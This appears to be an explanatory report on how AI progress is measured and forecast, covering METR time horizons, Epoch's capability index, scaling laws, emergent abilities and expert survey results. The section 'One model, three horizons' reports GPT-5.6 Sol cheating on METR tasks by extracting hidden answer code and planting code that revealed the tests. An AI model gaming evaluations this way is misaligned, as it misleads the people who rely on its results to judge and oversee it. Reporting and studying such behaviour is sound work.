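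Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves, so its method doesn't assume the exponential growth it found. But a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that becomes good enough for the 3-minute tasks can also do many of the 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement.

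This may explain some of the very fast growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released that year, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new tasks, so the models that followed crossed most of the flat stretch before reaching an hour. It can't explain the later rise from one hour to twelve.

### Too few long tasks

METR's tasks were becoming too easy almost as soon as it added the new ones. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people successfully on just five of those, so the times for the rest are estimates.

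METR compared some of its estimates of task length with real times and concluded that 80% of them are within a factor of four of the truth, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take four. The tasks with the longest estimates are also more likely to be overestimated, because some are in that group only through error. This makes the strongest models look better than they are. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR considers any reduction from zero to 60% possible.

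Because there are so few long tasks, a handful can change the result a lot. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mostly because it had done extremely well on a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning programs. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by no more than 10%.

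The curve can also give odd results at the edge of the data. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon rose, as it should, almost doubling to over two hours.

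METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and better statistics can't fix this narrower problem. METR recommends treating a two-hour task as one that would take a freelancer or new employee two hours, since someone who already knows the project would be faster. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in areas such as self-driving and operating a computer grew at similar exponential rates but had very different lengths.

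### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't settle on a horizon because the model cheated so often. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass. Its horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

- As failures, which is METR's standard rule, they gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours.
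- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.
- As successes, they gave more than 270 hours.

The standard rule underrates Sol if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting cheating as success credits it with work it didn't do. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those benchmark scores and had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

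METR published a new round of measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new measurements include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

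### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's approach doesn't require timing anyone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to place models on one scale even if they never took the same test, and Epoch uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Each model m has an ability a. Each benchmark k has a difficulty d and a slope s, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability:

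score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_k (a_m − d_k)))

Software chooses all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Models scored on several tests connect older models to newer ones. Suppose every slope is 1. An old model scores 50% on an easy test, a middle model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on a hard one, and a new model scores 50% on the hard test. The middle model is then 2 units above the old one and 2 units below the new one, so the new model is 4 units above the old one. The new model's predicted score on the easy test is therefore 98%, and nobody has to run the test to get this estimate. Without the middle model, there would be no way to compare the other two.

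The starting point of the scale is arbitrary, as with arena ratings. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, tool use, knowledge and writing.

These are Epoch AI's scores for some of the leading models, with the pace between them:

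| Model | Date | ECI | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The rate of progress calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are compared, so Epoch fits lines to the best scores over time. Using data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. Because only a few models set records each year, the finding that progress sped up is more reliable than the exact month when it did.

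The pace has stayed fairly steady since then. Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI used its own version of the index and estimated 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

### What one number leaves out

A steady gain of 14 points a year may not mean steady progress in practice. Nobody knows how much one point matters to a user, or whether the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 130 to 140. Human time is much easier to interpret, which is the main advantage of METR's method. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes combining the two by estimating each task's difficulty from models' results and then calibrating that scale to human completion times. Researchers could then predict how long people need for new tasks without timing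 them, although the predictions would still depend on the tasks for which human times exist.

The ECI also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. More mathematics tests would favour models that are good at mathematics, and any faults in the benchmarks carry over to the index. A single score can't show that one model is excellent at coding and poor at writing while another is average at both. Existing scores can also change, because Epoch recalculates the whole scale when it adds results. The changes seem small so far. Epoch's tables list o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one.

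Estimates of progress also depend on which models are included. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR reported on November 5, 2026 that scores on the company's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because METR included newer, unreleased models.

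METR says 1.9 could overstate the change because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors for part of this period, which can speed up one company's progress without changing how fast the industry's best score rises. Outsiders can't examine the question much further because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

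### Results on real work

Companies have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports large gains within seven months:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gains are evidence of progress, although OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. The success rates are still surprisingly low. For METR's tasks in the middle of those two ranges, the curve METR fitted to Opus 4.5 in 2025 implies success rates of about 58% and 48%. OpenAI's agents of October 2026 did worse than that on real tasks, even though Opus 4.5 is almost a year older.

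A single time horizon can't describe how well OpenAI's agents did on three kinds of work, because success depended more on the kind of work than on the length of the task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons instead. He puts them at about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours. For newer models, which METR hadn't measured, Naam uses the rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. His estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

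Part of that gap comes from the people being timed. METR's times come from people new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Using an 80% success threshold also makes the gap look larger. Suppose 15% of real tasks fail whatever their length, because the request was ambiguous or a tool was broken. Reaching 80% overall then requires about 94% on the remaining tasks. On Opus 4.5's curve, the 80% horizon would drop from 27 minutes to 2.5 minutes, while the 50% horizon would drop by less than half, from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 2 hours 37 minutes. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for problems of this kind and says his conclusions hardly depend on the adjustment.

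His title still overstates his case, because METR's chart can be accurate for METR's tasks. But he has good evidence that people shouldn't read the chart as a forecast of what an agent will do in an office. Hong found the same limitation in Epoch's index, using tasks from Epoch's own staff.

The gap between completing tasks and delivering a product is wider still. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while planning, testing and reviewing take as long as before, the release takes 77% of the original time, so a team could publish 30% more releases. Some of the extra activity may also be small changes that would never have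 justified a release.

The same reasoning applies to estimates by AI companies' staff. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into them. Even an employee who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

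## How forecasts are drawn from trends and scaling laws

Most forecasts of AI capability extrapolate a trend line. Some trend lines plot results by date, as with time horizons and capability indices. Others relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers rely heavily on this second kind because they can train several small models cheaply and calculate how well a large one will perform before paying to train it.

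### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size, data or training compute. Some of the laws that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) held over more than seven orders of magnitude. With enough data, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. The laws also implied that developers should spend extra compute mostly on larger models and very little on more text.

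Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected that advice after training over 400 models. They used this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The other two terms are the extra loss from a limited network and from limited training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, and *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) uses exponents of a = 0.336 and b = 0.283. With these values, the formula shows what was wrong with DeepMind's Gopher, and why its successor Chinchilla did better:

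| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.98 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.09 | 0.15 | 1.93 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same compute to train, but Gopher was too big for the amount of text it trained on. Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over 7 points higher than Gopher, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

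The earlier advice was wrong partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. Training normally makes smaller adjustments to the parameters as it goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for these adjustments in every run, so losses measured partway through a run were higher than they would have been in a run planned to end there. Many of their models were also very small. A flaw shared by the data points can lead to a bad recommendation even when a line fits them over seven orders of magnitude. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large trained on 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

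*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the corrected rule as roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. But the rule only minimises the loss for a given training budget, and developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends because small models cost less to run.

### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over all tokens, so a large change in one ability can barely affect it. Suppose one token in every 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives those answers rises from 1% to 99%. The model can now do sums, but this lowers its average loss by less than 0.005.

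OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 shows both sides of this. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It also predicted part of the results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. For this it used the share of attempts at each problem that succeed, averaged over a group of problems:

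−average of log(success rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. If each tenfold increase in compute divides the left side by 1.5, the success rate on a single problem would go from 10% to 22%, then 36%, then 51%.

This method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions, registered before training ended, were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The result is good evidence that developers can forecast improvement at tasks where small models occasionally succeed, but little evidence that they can do so for tasks where small models always fail.

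Another test, Hindsight Neglect, measures whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it, but GPT-4 did much better.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

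Extending a trend can mislead forecasters, as results on the Word in Context test show. In this test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar basic design but used about eight times the training compute, later beat chance. A forecast that extended the trend in the GPT-3 results would have predicted no progress.

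Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come from the researchers' choice of score. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and errors are independent:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

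The middle column rises gradually while the last one rises steeply, as with the sale poster that a single wrong character would spoil. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers gave models credit for partly correct sums, the improvement became gradual. Small tests make jumps look even sharper, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

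Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that loss was improving while the scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on tasks where the model only picks a category, so there is no long answer that a single error could make wrong.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer score shows steady improvement. The answer depends partly on how emergence is defined. A phone number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless, so the jump is real to the user even if a researcher could have predicted it.

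### What later studies settled

Finer measurement helps with forecasting. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes a test that samples answers until one passes, so it can measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. The paper also derives a formula much like OpenAI's for predicting success rates from the scaling law for loss.

But a finer score doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test began to improve only once a model's loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. This suggests that loss is a better guide than model size, but it helps a forecaster only if earlier models have shown where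 the turning point is for that task.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identified another obstacle to forecasting in multiple-choice tests. A model's choice depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. For example, a small model that gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each wrong answer 1% chooses correctly, but a larger model that gives the right answer 6% and one wrong answer 7% chooses incorrectly, even though the probability of the right answer has tripled.

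On one science test, the probability that models assigned to the right answer, out of all possible tokens, correlated strongly with training compute for about 90% of questions. When the researchers considered only the answer choices listed in each question, the share fell to about 40%. Switching to a smoother score did not fix the problem, which makes it less likely that better metrics alone would make abilities predictable.

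All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the jumps on tasks with long exact answers, but not every jump. None of these studies offers a reliable way to predict how much compute a model will need for a task that every smaller model fails. Reasoning models are also hard to forecast because scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

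### Three forecasts from one measurement

Forecasters who extend a trend over time don't need to know how much compute future models will use, but they have to choose a growth rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every T days, it will be this long after t days:

horizon = 12 hours × 2^(t/T)

The first two rows below use METR's doubling times for models since 2024 and since 2023. The third uses a doubling time close to the seven months METR originally reported for 2019 to 2025.

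| Doubling time | February 2027 | February 2028 | Reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 206 hours | 3,500 hours | Late 2027 |
| 131 days | 83 hours | 570 hours | Autumn 2028 |
| 207 days | 41 hours | 140 hours | Spring 2030 |

The forecasts differ by a factor of five after one year and a factor of 25 after two. A short window reflects recent changes faster, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual release can shift the trend line a lot. A long window is steadier but includes models from before companies trained them to reason at length.

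Changing the test matters too. The 109-day doubling time from METR's older tasks would give 122 hours in February 2027 instead of 206.

The required success rate affects the forecast even more. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour. Starting from one hour, the three growth rates give about 17, 7 and 3 hours a year later. If both horizons grow at the same rate, the 80% horizon would reach 12 hours 10 months to two years after the 50% horizon did.

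An error in the doubling time grows with every doubling, so over long periods it affects a forecast more than an error in the starting value does. METR's rough correction for overestimated task lengths, which lowers the starting value, would delay every later milestone by the same 58 days at the fastest growth rate, or 135 days at the slowest.

New measurements haven't yet shown which rate is right. Extrapolating from February at the three rates gives about 31, 23 and 18 hours for June. METR's 95% range for GPT-5.6 Sol that month, 5 to 40 hours under its standard rule, included all three.

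### Why progress could slow down

All these projections assume that whatever has driven progress will keep growing as fast as before. One driver is compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tenfold growth in training compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. They treat more efficient algorithms as equivalent to extra compute, and use an estimate that efficiency triples each year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Combining these figures shows how much depends on compute:

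| Yearly growth in training compute | Index points gained per year |
|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 17 |
| 2 times | 12 |
| None | 7 |

The top row is slightly above the 14 to 16 points a year in recent measurements. The bottom row may be too high, because there is evidence that new algorithms help large models more than small ones. If so, algorithmic progress would also slow once compute stopped growing.

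Growth in training compute could slow. It can't outpace growth in the supply of chips indefinitely, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Power and capital could also limit it. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

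Data could also run short. Training with 100 times the compute calls for ten times the text under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress has come from improvements in data, such as better filtering, which may be a one-time gain. Others think new algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning improves models inefficiently, and that most of its benefit comes from letting them reason for longer. Longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas a company pays for training once. Ord also argues that growth in the compute used for training on text has stalled.

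In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expected only a modest slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". In February 2026, he thought companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as training on text, and then perhaps tenfold again. He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on each task, and a chart without costs wouldn't show this. His forecast is therefore hard to test with time horizons alone, and most of the period it covers is still ahead.

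*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that even if investment stopped growing relative to the economy, better algorithms and hardware would still increase effective compute about 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, that would add about 9 index points a year. Both sides could then be right, since progress would be clearly slower than 14 points a year but still very fast.

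### Why progress could speed up

The main argument for acceleration is that AI increasingly helps to develop AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this could keep speeding up progress even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if this product is greater than 1:

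return on research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency

One estimate of the return on research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The last of the three factors is about 6.5, so for their product to exceed 1, the middle factor, the gain in research productivity per index point, has to be above 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one index point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

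The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after the index had risen by 16 points. That is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing. Even if the threshold isn't met, AI can still speed up research while companies keep adding staff and chips.

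The 15% threshold is uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than threefold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold, the threshold would be about 18%. If it grew tenfold and research effort only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated gain. But tenfold growth may have required research effort to grow much faster, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for determining whether acceleration will occur.

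Cunningham and colleagues also collect the AI companies' own evidence:

- Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This measures activity, not useful results.
- In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. This is closer to a test of research judgement, but Anthropic ran it on its own model.
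- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, it isn't clear whether coding now takes 1% of that compute or half of it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The companies' figures support the claim that AI does a growing part of their research, but they don't show how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

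Experiments could limit the effect, because faster coding doesn't reduce the number of chips they need. In 2024, OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in work that software can check, such as programming and mathematics. Benchmarks contain a lot of this work, so a capability index could start rising faster while AI improved at messier jobs no faster than before.

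## How expert and crowd forecasts have turned out

People also forecast AI progress by judgement, without fitting a line to data. Researchers answer surveys, volunteers enter probabilities on forecasting sites, and bloggers make bets. Of the forecasts that can now be checked, many predicted advances years too late and some predicted them too early. In several cases, whether the forecast was right depends on a few words in the question.

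### The milestones of 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 machine-learning researchers to a survey in May and June 2016. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and each question went to a random subset of the researchers. The median date for a milestone is when the combined answers gave it a 50% chance of having been reached.

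| Milestone | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best humans | 2019 | Not met on time |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Grandmaster level in 2019, best players untested |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | Probably met in 2023 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | Not yet due |
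| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Probably met in 2025 |
| Do publishable mathematics research | 2059 | Disputed in 2026 |

The StarCraft question was about beating "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least 50% of the time. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in October 2019. If that counts, the researchers' forecast was almost three years too late. But AlphaStar never played a formal match against a world champion, and 2022 passed without anyone showing that AI could do what the question actually described. By that standard, the forecast was too early. A rule requiring the program to play from video of the screen would exclude AlphaStar, because it received data about units directly from the game's software.

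Only 24 people answered the StarCraft question, and the median is imprecise. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a follow-up survey from 2019, gives two values for the 2016 forecast, 2022.5 and 2023.3. It also shows that by 2019 researchers expected the Angry Birds milestone in late 2022, over three years later than the original median.

The essay had to get high grades in a history class and "pass plagiarism detectors". In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US History exam, a high-school exam that includes essays. Plagiarism detectors in 2016 looked for copied passages, so an essay by GPT-4 would usually pass. The milestone is much harder if the phrase covers today's AI detectors, because the best of them catch nearly all machine-written articles.

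The largest errors were in mathematics. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. This result came about 24 years before the median forecast date.

For mathematics research, AI had to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and also come up with the theorems. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts come closest to "routinely", but people supplied most or all of the problems, and mathematicians are still checking the proofs. According to *AI #196*, a November 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Even if that proof holds up, it would not meet the 2016 wording, because a person took part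 and Riemann posed the problem in 1859.

### The date for beating humans at everything

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

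| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 and 2023 HLMI dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The results of the latest round, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table leaves out the 2019 survey because it defined HLMI differently, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes.

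The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, with each round moving the date earlier. Forecasters who had already taken all the evidence into account should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier, so three revisions in the same direction are some evidence that the earlier rounds put HLMI too late. This evidence is weak because a few events, such as the release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, may have caused most of the change.

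The gap between the two columns is a bigger problem for anyone using these dates. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. In the latest round it is 56 years later, almost three times the total shift in the HLMI date since 2016. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large. In 2016, a smaller difference in wording also changed the forecasts for every event. Some people gave the year by which an event would have a certain probability, and others gave the probability for a certain year, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two sets of forecasts.

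The forecast date also depends on who is surveyed. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. For the latest round, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. The leading AI companies now publish less at such venues, so their staff are probably under-represented. They see new models first but also have a financial interest in fast progress, so including more of them wouldn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

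### Mathematics tests that fell early

Benchmark forecasts are easier to score because each one is a number for a set date. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on the site Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best accuracy on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

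| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters seem to have anchored on the latest result. The record on MATH was 6.9% when they made their forecasts, and their forecast of 12.7% implied that the odds of a correct answer would roughly double in a year. The odds rose about 14-fold. The contest's forecast for 2025 was 52%, so the actual result came three years early.

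A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* recalled that the only results available at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 answering without step-by-step reasoning. Google's Minerva, the record-breaking model, was trained on a lot of mathematical text and wrote out its reasoning. Google then took the most common answer from many attempts. Forecasters couldn't have predicted how much these methods would help by extrapolating from the earlier results.

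But luck affected the size of this error. Google posted its paper on June 29, 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then the published record was 6.9%, so if the deadline had been two days earlier, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. When progress comes in a few large jumps, a yearly deadline can make forecasters who expect steady progress look badly wrong in either direction.

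The contest's software may have made forecasters look more confident than they were, because it limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. One contestant thought that without this limit their range might have included the MMLU result, but that their MATH forecast would very likely still have missed. The forecasts did not all underestimate progress, since models improved more slowly than the crowd expected at resisting images designed to fool them.

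A year later, Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* compared the Hypermind contestants with other groups and found that AI experts had done fairly well, although he had suspected the year before that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. One or two benchmarks are not enough to rank groups of forecasters.

The experts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It also included superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, so bad luck on one question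 is a poor explanation for their errors.

The institute now runs a regular panel of experts, forecasters and members of the public and tracks their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The panel's experts again underestimated the pace of progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult competitive-programming problems. People who follow AI professionally also underestimate its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's January forecast of METR's 50% time horizon for the end of 2026, which already looked too low by early March.

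### AI 2027, too fast and then too slow

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates AI research during 2027, and progress then speeds up enormously. The title suggests more confidence in that date than the forecasters had. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date to 2028, and that 2027 was only his most likely single year. Someone can give 2027 a 25% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen later.

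In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, two years of the scenario would take about three. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did.

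Their forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

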